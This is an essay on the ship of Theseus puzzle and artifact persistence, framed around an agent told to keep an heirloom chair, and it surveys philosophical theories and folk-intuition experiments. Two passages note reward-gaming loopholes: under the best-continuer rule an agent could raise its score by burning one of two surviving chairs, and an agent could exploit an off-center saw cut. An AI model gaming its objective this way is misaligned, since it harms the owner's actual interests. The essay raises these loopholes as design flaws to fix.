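If the old planks had rotted in the pile, most people would call the repaired ship the original. If the Athenians had instead taken the ship apart and rebuilt it without replacing any planks, most people would call the rebuilt ship the original. These judgments conflict only when both ships exist. This suggests that a later ship is the original if it continues the original well enough and better than any other ship does. If two ships continue it equally well, neither is the original.

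On this view, the repaired ship's identity depends on what happens elsewhere. Pickup asks how anything people do with the old planks could affect whether the repaired ship is the original. Suppose a cousin takes the heirloom chair's old parts home and assembles them in a garage. If the two chairs are then equally good candidates for being the heirloom, the renewed chair in the workshop stops being the heirloom, although nobody has touched it and its owner may never hear about the other chair.

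Another, more formal objection relies on the principle, which philosophers generally accept, that if a and b are one thing, they could not have been two. In a possible world where nobody builds a ship from the old planks, the repaired ship is the original. It should then also be the original in a world where someone does, but under the rule for ties it is not.

Defenders could accept that identity depends on outside facts, just as a chair can become the oldest in the workshop because someone burns an older one. But different chairs can be the oldest at different times, while identity is supposed to be a relation between a chair and itself.

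The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that more sophisticated versions of the theory, such as Robert Nozick's, avoid the formal objection. One way to do this is to say that the ship at the dock is a different ship in each world. If nobody reassembles the old planks, the ship at the dock is the original. If someone does, it is a new ship that looks just like the original and contains the same replacement planks. Then no single pair of things is identical in one world and distinct in the other. This is consistent, but it implies that the cousin, by screwing some old parts together in a garage, creates a new chair in the workshop without touching anything there. I find that harder to accept than the original puzzle.

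### Two ships all along

David Lewis rejected claim 1, that there was only one ship at the start. He thought that objects extend through time as well as space, and that they have temporal parts as well as spatial ones. The ship on a certain Monday is a part of the whole ship, much as the bow is. On this view, there were two ships from the start, the repaired ship and the rebuilt ship, and they share the temporal parts from before the planks were separated, as two roads can share a stretch of pavement before they fork.

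Lewis could therefore keep ordinary identity, which he called "utterly simple and unproblematic", and explain why both later ships seem to have been the original. The grandparent sat in both the renewed chair and the rebuilt chair, because the two chairs shared a part at the time.

The obvious problem is that there were two chairs where everyone saw one. Whether the workshop held four or five chairs last year would depend on what the carpenter did this year. Lewis could soften this by counting chairs that share their present parts as one, so that an inventory taken last year would correctly list four. But the theory is usually combined with the principle that any collection of things makes up a further thing. The Y then contains an indefinite number of ships, including one that consists only of the stem and another that consists only of a branch. Another objection, inspired by Frank Jackson,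 is that if each moment of an object's existence is a new part, the matter of the universe is constantly being replaced by definition, although physicists ought to settle whether it is.

Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley defend a variation in which a ship is a single momentary stage, not the whole series. When people say that a ship "will be" in port tomorrow, they mean that a suitably related stage, called a counterpart, will be there. A stage can have two counterparts at the same later time, so there was one ship at the start, and each of the two later ships "was the original" in this sense. Claim 4 fails for the counterpart relation, although it still holds for strict identity. The drawback is that nothing people point to lasts longer than an instant, except through its counterparts.

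A few other philosophers, including André Gallois, hold that the repaired and rebuilt ships really were identical at first and are distinct now. They restrict transitivity to identities at a single time. Ralf Bader objects that this restriction is not enough to avoid contradiction. Suppose two objects both split, and a piece of one fuses with a piece of the other. The fused object would have been identical, at the earlier time, to each of the two original objects, which were never identical to each other.

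### The same what?

Peter Geach argued that it makes no sense to say that two things are "the same" without saying the same what. If a jeweler melts down a gold ring and makes a brooch from it, the ring and the brooch are the same gold but not the same piece of jewelry. In Geach's own example, Lord Newriche discusses coats of arms with the same herald on two days but talks to two different men, because the college of heralds changed its staff overnight.

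Nicholas Griffin applied this idea to the ships. On his view, the repaired ship is the same ship as the original but a different collection of planks, while the rebuilt ship is the same collection of planks but a different ship. Claim 4 is then valid only if "identical" keeps one meaning throughout, either "the same ship" or "the same collection of planks", and neither reading produces a contradiction.

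But the rebuilt ship also seemed to be the same ship, and Griffin's answer gives no reason to deny it. Relative identity also weakens Leibniz's Law. If two things can be the same dog but differ in other ways, the view needs a rule for which properties they must share. For example, if x is a Dalmatian and y is the same dog, then surely y is a Dalmatian too. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that philosophers have done little systematic work on this question.

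Relative identity is appealing partly because of how counting works. Gottlob Frege observed that the *Iliad* is one poem but twenty-four books, so a number applies to something only under a concept. Hilary Putnam asked how many objects are in a room with a table, a chair, a book and a spoon. The answer "four" leaves out the pages of the book. If a count depends on the kind of thing being counted, and two things count as two when they are not identical, then identity seems to depend on the kind too.

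Massimiliano Carrara rejects this inference in a paper published in *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009). If someone points to a pile of cards and says "that is one", the listener needs to know whether the speaker means packs or cards. But once the speaker has specified packs, "there is one" means only that any packs x and y on the table are identical in the ordinary sense. The kind determines what to count, and we don't need a special relation of being the same pack.

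Carrara also explains why the inference is tempting for artifacts. "Artifact" isn't a sortal, because it provides no rule for deciding whether this artifact is the same as that one. Having the same original matter isn't enough, since someone can build a chair from the wood of an old table. The identity of the maker matters for a painting but hardly for a mass-produced chair. People therefore have to name a more specific kind, such as "chair", before they can count artifacts. This seems right, and it means that the agent can use the concept "chair" to count the candidates for the heirloom (two) but not to choose between them.

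The encyclopedia's article suggests a further refinement that handles the exchanged chairs better. The agent compares each chair with a fixed original instead of the chair that stood there before the last repair. Two chairs are the same, relative to that original, if each differs from it by at most one part. By this standard, the heirloom is still by the window after the carpenter exchanges the seats, but moves to the door when the carpenter exchanges the backs. It is also by the door after all three exchanges, as it should be. The limit of one part is artificial, and a designer could choose another, but any such limit can produce these jumps.

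### No ships at all

Peter van Inwagen had a more drastic reason for giving up claim 1. He held that there are no ships. *When Are Objects Parts?* defines what it is for some things to compose an object: none of them overlap, they are all parts of it, and every part of it shares a part with at least one of them. This definition leaves open when things do compose an object. In later work, van Inwagen answered that they do so only when they make up a living thing. On this view, there are particles arranged like a ship, but there is no ship in addition to them.

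Peter Unger reached a similar conclusion about ordinary objects. Removing a single atom never seems to turn a ship into something that isn't a ship. If it never did, someone could remove atoms until only one was left and still have a ship, which is absurd. Unger concluded that there were never any ships. Most people would rather conclude that "ship" is vague, and that one of the removals makes a difference even if nobody can say which.

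Denying that ships exist removes the contradiction, since there are then no ships to be the same or different. But the captain still has to decide which of the two groups of particles arranged like ships his vow was about.

### Which chair to carry out of the fire

Each position gives the agent a rule for scoring the outcomes of the fire. In the table, an outcome scores 1 if the owner still has the heirloom and 0 otherwise. The scores assume that the old parts have lost a little wood through ordinary wear, and that the best-continuer rule counts the two chairs as tied and compares only chairs that exist after the fire.

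| Rule for tracing the heirloom | Both chairs survive | Only the renewed chair survives | Only the rebuilt chair survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original wood in the shape of a chair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly the original parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An unbroken history as a chair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The best continuer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any counterpart of the original | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Baker's view gives the same scores as an unbroken history. Griffin's version of relative identity does too if the owner wants the same chair, but if the owner wants the same wood, its scores match the first row. On Lewis's view, there were two chairs when the owner gave the order, and "the heirloom" didn't distinguish between them. To do its best for both chairs, the agent would have to save both. Someone who agrees with van Inwagen would have to restate the goal in terms of particles arranged like a chair and choose one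 of these rules for tracing the arrangement.

The best-continuer rule is the only one here that makes saving both chairs worse than saving one. If both survived the fire, an agent with this rule could raise its score from 0 to 1 by burning either one. A designer could remove this incentive by breaking ties in favor of the renewed chair. The score would then be 1 whenever at least one chair survived, so the agent would have no reason to save the second.

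The disagreement between the first and third rows matters most when the agent can save only one chair, but the metaphysics doesn't settle which one to save. An owner could agree with Wiggins that the renewed chair is the heirloom and still want the rebuilt one, because it contains the wood that the grandparent touched. Derek Parfit argued that identity may not be what matters when a person divides. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the same answer for the ships, in which case the original ship's owner would be entitled to both, whichever one is the original.

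An agent that couldn't ask the owner would have to guess. If it thought the owner was 70% likely to care about the original wood and 30% likely to care about the unbroken history, saving the rebuilt chair would have an expected score of 0.7 and saving the renewed chair 0.3.

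## Does an artifact survive being taken apart, repaired or divided in two?

If the rebuilt chair is the heirloom, then a chair must be able to exist as a pile of parts, or to stop existing and later exist again. The same question arises when the mover takes the heirloom apart for an hour to get it through a door, even though no parts are replaced. Only one chair could be the heirloom afterwards, but it is unclear whether the heirloom existed during that hour.

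A goal about the heirloom fails if the heirloom exists but is not as the owner wanted, for example because nobody can sit on it. If the heirloom no longer exists, the goal has lost its object. Either problem can be temporary, but an agent that thought the heirloom was gone for good might burn the parts as scrap.

### A watch in pieces on a bench

The usual example is a watch that a watchmaker takes apart to clean and then puts back together. The watch may have existed in pieces on the bench, or it may have stopped existing and then come back. It may also have stopped existing for good, in which case the watchmaker made a new watch from the old parts.

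E. J. Lowe held that a watch taken apart in a workshop still exists while it is in pieces. *On the Ship of Theseus* (Keki, 2018) explains that Lowe thought someone could quite properly tell a visitor to the workshop, "That is Jones's watch". Lowe also cited John Locke's principle that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence. If Jones gets the same watch back, the principle seems to imply that it never stopped existing.

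Lowe did not think that ships survive being taken apart as watches do, because people design watches, but not ships, to come apart. Keki finds the distinction arbitrary, since a visitor to a warehouse might recognize a ship from its planks. The rule also seems awkward for chairs. By Lowe's rule, a flat-pack chair would still be a chair in pieces, because its maker expects people to take it apart, but a chair that a joiner had glued together would not, even if a carpenter could have both back in use within an hour.

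Henry Laycock, whom Keki quotes, found it hard to see why people could not in principle dismantle and rebuild any object. He noted that some tents, trombones and guns may spend most or even all of their existence in pieces. This is a good argument for Lowe's view of the watch. A tent that nobody has ever pitched is still a tent, so at least some artifacts can exist without being in one piece.

It is harder to say when a scattered object ends. In the lecture notes *The Ship of Theseus*, Dorr (2006) asks about a ship whose rudder someone removes and later reattaches. While the rudder is off, either it is not part of the ship or the ship is scattered, and it is unclear what to say if nobody ever reattaches it. If removed parts always remained parts, an heirloom whose four legs had been replaced, with the old ones kept in a loft, would have eight legs.

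The second possibility is that the watch ceases to exist and later comes back. Merricks (2001), in *How to Live Forever without Saving your Soul*, compares this to a time machine whose passenger vanishes and reappears years later, skipping the years between. The story may be impossible, but it does not contradict itself as a story about a round square does. *The Metaphysical Problem of Intermittent Existence and the Possibility of Resurrection* (2003) defends the view that even a cremated human organism could exist again after a gap.

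Merricks also doubts that Locke meant to forbid gaps in a thing's existence. The principle may mean only that a thing has a single first moment, which a watch could have even if it later stopped existing for an afternoon. Locke's theory of persons allows someone to die, cease to exist and live again.

Much of Lowe's case about the ship of Theseus depends on denying that a ship can cease to exist and then return. In Dorr's reconstruction, if the rebuilt ship is the original and there were no gaps in its existence, it must have existed when workers had replaced only a few planks, with most of it in the harbor and the rest elsewhere. But there was also a ship entirely in the harbor at that time, and Lowe denied that two ships can share most of their parts. Someone who accepts gaps can reply that the original did not exist for a while.

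Keki uses Michael Burke's example of a sofa bed as evidence that people already accept gaps in an object's existence. When the sofa bed is folded, there is both a bed and a sofa. If unfolding it ends the sofa's existence, then folding it again either brings back the same sofa or creates a new one. But the sofa may still exist when unfolded, just as the bed may still exist when folded, so the example is not decisive.

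The main objection to gaps in an artifact's existence is that nothing seems to connect the earlier thing with the later one. *Recent Work on Identity Over Time* (Sider 2000) describes Eli Hirsch's proposal that two stages belong to the same watch if an unbroken series of watch-stages links them. As stated, the proposal doesn't cover a watch that someone takes apart and reassembles, though Hirsch discusses how to modify it. The obvious fix is to say that having the same parts in the same arrangement is enough to make it the same watch.

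Merricks gives two reasons why reassembling a human body's former parts may not bring that body back, and both apply to chairs. Reassembling the atoms he contained at age five would not produce his body, and a carpenter could build a chair from parts that the heirloom chair lost decades ago while the heirloom stood beside it. Two bodies can also have contained the same atoms at different times, as after cannibalism, and those atoms cannot go back into both. The same is true of a leg that has belonged to two chairs. Merricks concludes that a person can stop existing and later exist again even if nothing explains why it is the same person. He treats evidence of identity as a separate question, so an agent could still use the parts to judge which chair it had.

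An argument for the third possibility, a new watch, can start from the claim in *Mereology and Truth-Making* (Simons 2015) that a thing exists at a given time because of the processes that sustain it. Even a stone depends on the forces that hold its parts together. A thing continues to exist if suitable processes follow the earlier ones, and otherwise it ceases to exist. Taking a chair apart stops the seat and legs from holding each other in place, so perhaps the chair ceases to exist. But the conclusion that the mover then builds a new chair also requires the premise that nothing can exist again after a gap.

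According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Mooney has recently defended the view that "statue" works like "teenager". On this view, nothing goes out of existence when someone flattens a clay statue, just as nobody dies by turning twenty. If the cousin turned the heirloom into a bookshelf, the same object could still exist without being a chair. Daniel Korman objects that the view would make a lion statue identical to an elephant statue later made from the same clay. Mooney compares this to saying that a lifeguard used to work in fast food. The comparison makes the view less strange, but the object's survival would matter little to an owner who wanted a chair.

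For the agent, the three accounts of the watch lead to different results.

| What happened to the heirloom while in parts | Goal: it exists at every moment | Goal: it exists when the owner returns | The same goal, if nobody reassembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It existed in pieces | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| It ceased to exist and came back | Loses its object for an hour | Succeeds | Loses its object |
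| It ceased to exist for good | Loses its object permanently | Loses its object permanently | Loses its object permanently |

The top row has a loophole, because if the heirloom still exists in pieces, the agent can meet either goal without reassembling it. A goal to have the heirloom in one piece when the owner returns closes the loophole and gives the agent the same reasons to act under either of the first two accounts. If a fire starts during the hour, for example, the agent should carry the parts to safety, whether they already are the heirloom or will become it again when reassembled.

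### What a repair should bring back

A mover tries to leave the chair exactly as it was, but a repair usually changes something. *Ethico Aesthetic Repairs*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, connects "repair" with the Latin *parare*, to make ready. Restoration aims to return a thing to a past ideal, while repair can make it work in a new way. A repair that departs too far from the original becomes a replacement.

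Suppose woodworm has weakened one of the heirloom's legs so badly that glue won't hold it.

| What the carpenter does | People can sit on it | Remaining original wood | Original appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the worms and leaves the leg alone | No | Keeps all of it | Yes |
| Screws a steel brace to the leg | Yes | Keeps nearly all of it | No |
| Fits a matching new leg | Yes | Loses a leg | Yes |

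Each choice gives up the chair's function, matter or form, and which loss is worst depends on what the owner values. Simons describes an Airbus named *St. Colmán* that has had a fair number of parts replaced during maintenance. An airline would be unlikely to keep a worn part just because it was original.

How much people care about an object's original parts can depend on the object and on why they want it. Keki reports David Wiggins's point that we care little what a watchmaker replaces in an ordinary watch but may care a great deal about one inherited from an ancestor. Someone who needed to sail would prefer the repaired ship of Theseus, while an antiquarian might prefer the one with the old planks.

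The meaning of "original" can also be unclear. Suppose the grandparent had replaced one of the heirloom's carved legs with a plain one they made themselves. Restoring the maker's design would mean throwing away that leg, which might be the part the owner values most.

London Bridge shows how these aims conflict. In 1968 an American businessman bought the bridge, which had crossed the Thames since 1831, and sent its outer stones to Arizona, where workers attached them to a new concrete structure. The result looks much like the old bridge and carries traffic, but concrete now bears the load that the stones once bore. The move met the goal of keeping a bridge with that appearance but not the goal of keeping the old structure, because reassembling the outer stones could not restore it.

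Conservators sometimes give priority to surviving original material. In 2000 the conservation organization ICCROM and two Latvian bodies adopted a charter on rebuilding lost monuments. It allows reconstruction after a disaster if the monument is exceptionally important, but requires adequate documentation and preservation of the remains in place. Clearing away the ruins to build a perfect copy would break that rule.

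How long a goal goes unmet depends on what the repair changes or removes. If the carpenter fits a new leg, a goal that people can sit on the heirloom goes unmet only until the carpenter finishes. If the carpenter adds a steel brace, a goal about the heirloom's appearance goes unmet until someone removes the brace. A goal to keep all the remaining original wood fails permanently if the carpenter burns the old leg, but not if the leg is stored and could be reattached. An agent that doesn't know what its owner values should therefore keep the old parts.

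A long series of repairs can also look like slowly moving the object elsewhere. Breckenridge (2018), in *Theseus, Imparting and Exparting*, asks why we should not say that the original ship moved in pieces while workers built another where it had stood. Keki discusses Christopher Hughes's case, in which workers then gradually return the old parts to the repaired ship, and worries that two ships would end up in the same place. This does not seem to follow, because the workers might have used up the rebuilt ship for parts. If a carpenter did the same with the heirloom, the owner would have a chair with both the original wood and an unbroken history.

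### Sawing through a chair or a table

Keki distinguishes the parts left by taking a chair apart from the pieces left by sawing through it. The distinction comes from Charles Krecz, who contrasted a heart in a living body with a fragment of a wineglass. The heart has a function that depends on the rest of the body, while the fragment is an arbitrary bit of glass. Keki thinks an object can continue to exist in parts as long as it is not shattered or beyond repair.

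If someone saws an heirloom chair down the middle and leaves no working chair, a goal to keep the heirloom seems to have nothing left to apply to. A carpenter might later join the halves with dowels and glue, leaving a chair a few millimeters narrower. Anyone who accepts that an object can stop existing and later exist again could then say that the heirloom was back. If the halves burn before they are rejoined, the heirloom is lost permanently.

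Cutting two centimeters off each leg leaves one chair and four scraps. The heirloom survives, so the goal succeeds throughout. This simple case still raises a puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a cup that loses its handle. Everything but the handle seems to have existed all along as a part of the cup. After the break, that part and the cup have the same atoms and fill the same space, but only the cup used to have a handle, so by Leibniz's Law they are two things. Van Inwagen's solution is to deny that the smaller object existed while the handle was attached. An agent could likewise keep track of a chair without listing every smaller chair that someone could carve from it.

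A long table, unlike a chair, can be cut in half to make two usable tables. Suppose the owner also has the grandparent's long table, which has eight legs. Someone cuts it into two identical short tables with four legs each and puts one in the kitchen and the other in the study. Each of the three simple answers to what happened to the original table has problems.

1. It is both short tables. But if each of them is the original, they are the same table, and they are in different rooms.
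2. It is only one of them. But nothing about either table gives it a better claim than the other.
3. It is neither. But if the half for the study had burned during the cut, the kitchen table would seem to be the original, only shorter. It is odd that the survival of the other half could make a difference.

The encyclopedia calls a case like this symmetrical because the short tables have the same claim to be the original, whereas the two ships of Theseus have different claims. So neither relative identity nor the distinction between an object and its matter helps to choose between the tables.

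Someone could keep the first answer by saying that one table is now in two rooms. Dorr compares this with the saints who could supposedly be in two places at once. But if the owner paints only the kitchen table green, the single table is both green and not green.

Sider presents the same argument about a person who divides into two. Parfit accepted that the original person ceases to exist, but thought this was not as bad as death. The third answer is even easier to accept for tables. Most people would say that a patient who lost half a brain and woke up with the same memories had survived, but it is much less obvious that a two-meter piece of a four-meter table is the same table. So after an even cut, the goal to keep the long table most plausibly has no object unless someone joins the halves again, although an owner who cared only about the old wood would still have nearly all of it.

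A table can survive an uneven cut, such as one that takes ten centimeters off one end. A designer might therefore have the agent treat the larger piece as the original. But the agent could then keep a perfect score by moving the saw one centimeter off center, a difference few owners would care about, while an exactly even cut would give it a score of 0.

### When the thing that divides is a thought

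Lewis's answer for the two ships also works for the tables: there were two tables all along, and they shared their temporal parts until the cut. Kovacs argues in *The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered* that a similar answer fails for some of the contents of a mind.

In Kovacs's example, surgeons move the two halves of Tom's brain into separate bodies. Tom calms himself throughout the operation by thinking that grass is green, and both resulting people are still thinking it afterwards. Tom's thought cannot be identical to both of the later thoughts, and identifying it with only one would be arbitrary. But nothing interrupted the thought, so it is hard to believe that it ended.

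Kovacs draws on Peter Geach's observation that people grasp the content of a thought all at once. Someone who thinks for a few seconds that grass is green doesn't first think "grass" and then "green", and doesn't seem to have a series of shorter thoughts with the same content. If thoughts have no temporal parts, a believer in temporal parts can't say that the two later thoughts shared an earlier part. The least bad answer is then that Tom already had two identical thoughts before the operation. Kovacs calls this the Problem of Splitting Mental Continuants, and argues that it also affects beliefs and desires. It plausibly doesn't affect pains and pleasures, because a long pain can consist of shorter ones.

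The problem matters for ethics because it affects what we should count. Kovacs discusses a puzzle from Rachael Briggs and Daniel Nolan in which five people could share a cake, and one of them will later divide seven times, into 128 people. If all 128 already exist, counting the people who benefit favors giving the whole cake to the person who will divide. Briggs and Nolan suggest measuring the welfare of each stage of a person instead. This works if welfare is pleasure, but Kovacs replies that if welfare is the satisfaction of desires, the desires may already be multiplied before the division. Kovacs has no solution that seems satisfactory.

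This last difficulty does not affect tables, because they have no desires, but the double counting can. Suppose an agent accepts that a table later cut in two was two tables all along, and it tries to save as many tables as it can. In a fire, it would count a table that someone plans to cut in half next week as two, and save it before an identical table that nobody plans to cut. If the agent counts tables that share all their present parts as one, it has no reason to save either table first.

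## What do people judge, and does function drive their judgments?

An owner who tells an agent to keep the heirloom probably has no theory of persistence in mind, so the goal depends on what people ordinarily mean by those words. If nearly everyone would call the renewed chair the same chair, an agent that follows Hobbes and carries the rebuilt one out of the fire has probably misunderstood the order, even if Hobbes's reasons were good. Philosophers often claim that common sense supports their side in these disputes, but they disagree about what it implies, and some have run experiments to find out.

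### Boats, organisms and rocks

In *Persistence through function preservation*, Rose (2014) tested whether people think an object survives a change when it keeps its function. One story used in the study is a version of the ship of Theseus. John built a rowboat called Drifter 30 years ago and has since replaced every plank. Last month he reassembled the old planks according to his original plans. Two friends want to borrow Drifter but disagree about which boat it is. Suzy thinks it is the renewed boat, and Andy thinks it is the rebuilt one. Participants marked their answer on a scale from 1 (Suzy is right) to 7 (Andy is right).

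The story had three versions. In one, the renewed boat sails perfectly and the rebuilt one sinks after a few minutes. In another, the outcomes are reversed. The third doesn't mention how well either boat works. Rose wrote similar stories about an organism and a rock that relieved John's eczema when he handled them. Each participant read one of the nine stories. Rose reports average ratings, not the percentage who sided with each friend. The averages below come from the 320 people who passed a comprehension check.

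| Object | Only the renewed object works | Function not mentioned | Only the rebuilt object works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowboat | 2.79 | 3.75 | 5.03 |
| Organism | 2.94 | 3.72 | 4.81 |
| Rock | 3.27 | 4.16 | 5.75 |

For all three objects, ratings shifted towards whichever candidate still worked. When the story didn't mention function, the average rating was close to 4, the midpoint of the scale. People disagreed a lot within each version, with individual ratings typically about two points from the average.

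The rowboat stories have a flaw. John replaced the planks as part of normal maintenance in the version where the renewed boat works, but in an attempt to improve the boat in the version where it sinks. People may think a boat is more likely to remain the same boat after maintenance than after an attempt to improve it. But this doesn't easily explain the similar results for the rock, because John replaced its pieces during experiments.

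Rose addressed two other explanations in a second experiment with 297 participants. Participants in the first might have assumed that John would never lend his friends a boat that sinks, or function might matter only when it benefits people. In the second, Suzy and Andy wanted to paint a portrait of Drifter, the organism gave off chemicals that attracted other microorganisms to keep it warm, and the rock was a good home for worms. The results hardly changed. For the rowboat, the average was 2.78 when only the renewed boat worked and 4.85 when only the rebuilt one did.

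Other experiments involved a single damaged object. In one, a biologist called Frank studies a rock that gives off chemicals which feed the worms in its crevices. The worms start to die, so Frank hits the rock with a hammer. Some participants read that he dented it, and others that he pounded it into dust-sized pieces. Afterwards, the rock either fed the worms again or did not. The 168 participants rated whether the rock had been destroyed, on a scale where 7 meant that it had not.

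| What Frank did | The worms keep dying | The worms recover |
|---|---|---|
| Dented the rock | 3.53 | 5.26 |
| Pounded it to dust | 3.28 | 5.13 |

People were about as willing to say that the rock survived when it was turned to dust as when it was dented. But two of Rose's other experiments suggest that damage does matter to people when they aren't told a function. The scale in those experiments was reversed, so 7 meant "definitely destroyed". People who read only that John had dented a rock gave an average of 2.06, and a separate group who read only that he had smashed one gave 5.58. People seem to judge by the damage until they learn what the object does, and then give its function much more weight.

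The participants might have based their judgments on whatever detail the story emphasized. Rose tested this with versions in which the rock either changed owners or stayed with the same one, and ownership made no difference.

### When do parts make up a whole?

When the mover takes the heirloom apart, someone might ask whether the heap of parts on the floor is one thing or several. In *Folk Mereology is Teleological*, Rose and Schaffer (2017) studied how people answer such questions. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, and "teleological" means concerned with purposes.

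In their first story, which came from van Inwagen, two political rivals shake hands. Participants said whether this created a new, larger object made up of both people. Most said no, and the average rating was 2.48 on a seven-point scale. When the story added that the handshake would be the model for a sculpture, the average rose to 4.86.

Philosophers have often guessed that people care whether the parts touch or stick together. To test this, Rose and Schaffer invented an object called a "gollywag". A researcher either superglued two gollywags together or just placed them in contact, and the pair either did nothing or supported the researcher's sore back. Glue made no detectable difference, but supporting the back raised the average rating from 3.85 to 5.15. The same pattern appeared when the researcher glued two mice together and found that the pair could sniff out explosives better than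 a dog.

In another set of stories, an avalanche leaves rocks across a man's lawn. People were more willing to say that the rocks made up an object if he decided that they would make his lawn beautiful, and even more willing if he rearranged them for that purpose. These stories are weaker evidence, because only the versions with a purpose mentioned that the man himself thought the rocks made up a new object.

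In the cleanest comparison, a man ties two ropes together to drag a rusty water heater out of his yard. The two versions of the story differ only in whether the heater moves. When it moved, 63% of participants said that he had created a single object, compared with 36% when it didn't. Since the knot was the same in both cases, people were apparently judging by whether the ropes did the job. Yet the owner of a broken chair would presumably still say that it was one chair, even though it can't hold anyone. The ropes had only just been joined, and people may be more willing to count something as a single object when it has a long history.

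Rose and Schaffer claim only that purpose is one of the things people consider. They also tested the view that any two things make up a third thing, which some philosophers think people would accept once they heard it explained. One character in the handshake story explained this view at length, but participants still tended to side with the character who said there were just two people.

In an earlier experiment that is closer to the mover example, Dink and Rips asked people whether a computer still existed after someone took it apart. People were more likely to say yes when the owner intended to put it back together. If the same is true of chairs, people would tend to say that the heirloom chair exists while the mover carries its parts through the door, but would be less sure about the same parts in a scrapyard.

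### Purpose or value?

People in the rowboat experiment could have been responding to value rather than function. De Freitas, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017) found that people are more likely to say that something survives a change for the better than a change for the worse, and a boat that floats is better than one that sinks.

Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, tried to separate the two. They ran four studies, each with 250 recruits, of whom between 168 and 203 passed the comprehension checks. In the first, an institute in Nazi Germany teaches mostly science and literature, along with some Nazi ideology. A new rector then makes one of four changes:

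| | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| It still teaches | Only academic subjects | Only Nazi ideology |
| It stops teaching | It becomes a Jewish aid organization | It becomes a chemical weapons laboratory |

Participants rated whether the old institute still existed, how well the change fitted its "true purpose", and how morally good the institute was afterwards. The other studies did the same with a rock band, a draft science paper and a hedge trimmer called Snippy. Snippy's new owner either replaces some of its parts with better or worse ones, or strips out the parts needed for gardening and uses the rest in a sculpture that celebrates diversity or racism.

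The team then used an algorithm to look for the causal model that best fitted the ratings. It starts with no arrows between the variables, keeps adding whichever arrow improves the fit most until no addition helps, and then removes any arrows that make the model worse. In all four studies, the only arrow that led directly to the judgment about survival came from the rating of purpose. People were much less likely to say that the institute survived when it changed for the worse, but in the model this was because they thought the change departed from its purpose.

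This is good evidence that judgments of purpose and survival go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. The team assigned the changes at random, but participants supplied the purpose ratings themselves. Someone who felt that the institute had changed beyond recognition might have given low ratings on both questions. Rose and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that ending all teaching is a bigger change than altering what the institute teaches. They reply that in most of the studies, making something better or worse shifted the moral ratings at least as much as changing its purpose shifted the purpose ratings. That reply doesn't rule out the worry, because neither rating measures how much the thing changed overall. They also acknowledge that participants may have taken the phrase "true purpose" to imply approval.

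The hedge trimmer is the most like a chair of the four. The quality of its new parts hardly affected whether people thought it survived. Putting it in a sculpture lowered the average rating from 4.68 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. But 3.45 is only a little below the midpoint, so people were far from certain that the trimmer was gone. They might be just as unsure about an heirloom that a cousin had turned into a bookshelf.

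### What if the object splits in two?

In *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity*, presented to the Cognitive Science Society in 2025, Zeng and Rips retested how function affects people's judgments about objects that split. In a typical case, Sam uses a tube called Gollywag for pole jumping. One morning he finds two smaller tubes in its place, and only one works for pole jumping. Participants saw a drawing and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each piece was to be the original. They saw 48 objects in all.

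Half of the objects had functions that depend on shape, like the pole's, and half had functions that depend on material, like soap's ability to remove stains. The effect of function appeared again among 58 students, who gave higher ratings to a piece that still worked. Keeping a function that depends on material raised the rating by about one point, while keeping one that depends on shape raised it by less than half as much.

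A second experiment, with 32 students, gave the same pattern and suggested a reason for it. Before rating the pieces, participants chose between "There was a gollywag in the garden" and "There was gollywag in the garden", so they had to treat the object either as a thing or as stuff. This choice accounted for about 28% of the effect of the type of function. Zeng and Rips think people use function as a clue to hidden changes. If a piece of a candle won't burn, something must have happened to the wax, whereas a piece of a pole that is useless for jumping may just be too short.

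If they are right, Rose's results for rocks may not carry over well to chairs. A rock gives off chemicals and relieves eczema because of what it is made of. Dust that still feeds the worms must be much the same stuff as before, so it is not so strange to say that the rock survived. A chair holds a person because of its shape, so it can't do that once it is dust.

Other researchers have also questioned whether function matters in its own right. Rose and Nichols argued that people think of a thing's purpose as its essence, partly because people judged that a bee which came to act like a spider really was a spider. Neufeld, and separately Joo and Yousif, challenged this. When a story said that the bee's insides, such as its DNA, had not changed, people were more likely to say it was still a bee. Function may therefore be evidence of something else that people care about more. For the heirloom,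 that could be its wood or its history, and an owner who knew what had happened to both might give less weight to whether the chair wobbled.

### Drifter in 22 countries

All these experiments used small samples, often of students or paid online workers. In 2020, Rose, Machery and colleagues published a much larger study, *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*. They translated a version of the Drifter story into 17 languages and gave it to 2,722 people in 22 countries. The story didn't mention whether one boat worked better than the other, so people had to choose between an unbroken history of maintenance and the original planks. Of the 2,426 who answered a comprehension question correctly, 64% chose the renewed boat.

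| Sample | Chose the renewed boat | Chose the rebuilt boat |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64% | 36% |
| Italy | 82% | 18% |
| Mongolia | 50% | 50% |
| Bedouins in Israel | 37% | 63% |
| Nasa people in Colombia | 29% | 71% |

The Bedouin sample had only 38 people, so its majority could be due to chance. In Spain, Britain and Indonesia, as in Mongolia, the split was too even to show a clear preference. The researchers suggest that traditional societies may give more weight to material, but two small samples are little support for such a broad claim. They also cite earlier work that found Yucatec Maya speakers classify objects by material more than English speakers do.

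People on both sides were confident, rating their certainty at about 79 out of 100 on average. More reflective people were more evenly split. Among those who got every question wrong on a short test of reflective thinking, 76% chose the renewed boat, compared with 58% of those who got every question right.

Rose and colleagues concluded that the ship of Theseus is a real puzzle that pulls people towards two incompatible answers, although most people can settle on one. Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues (2020) objected in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* that the data don't show this, because a puzzle creates a conflict within one person and the study found disagreement between people. Some readers think that the novelist Elena Ferrante is really the historian Marcella Marmo and others that she is the writer Domenico Starnone, but nobody concludes from this disagreement that identity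 is paradoxical.

People in the study also had no way to express such a conflict, because they could not answer "both", "neither" or "I don't know". Campdelacreu and colleagues proposed telling the story in three steps. People would first consider a wall whose bricks are gradually replaced, then a watch that is taken apart and reassembled, and finally the ship, where the two principles conflict.

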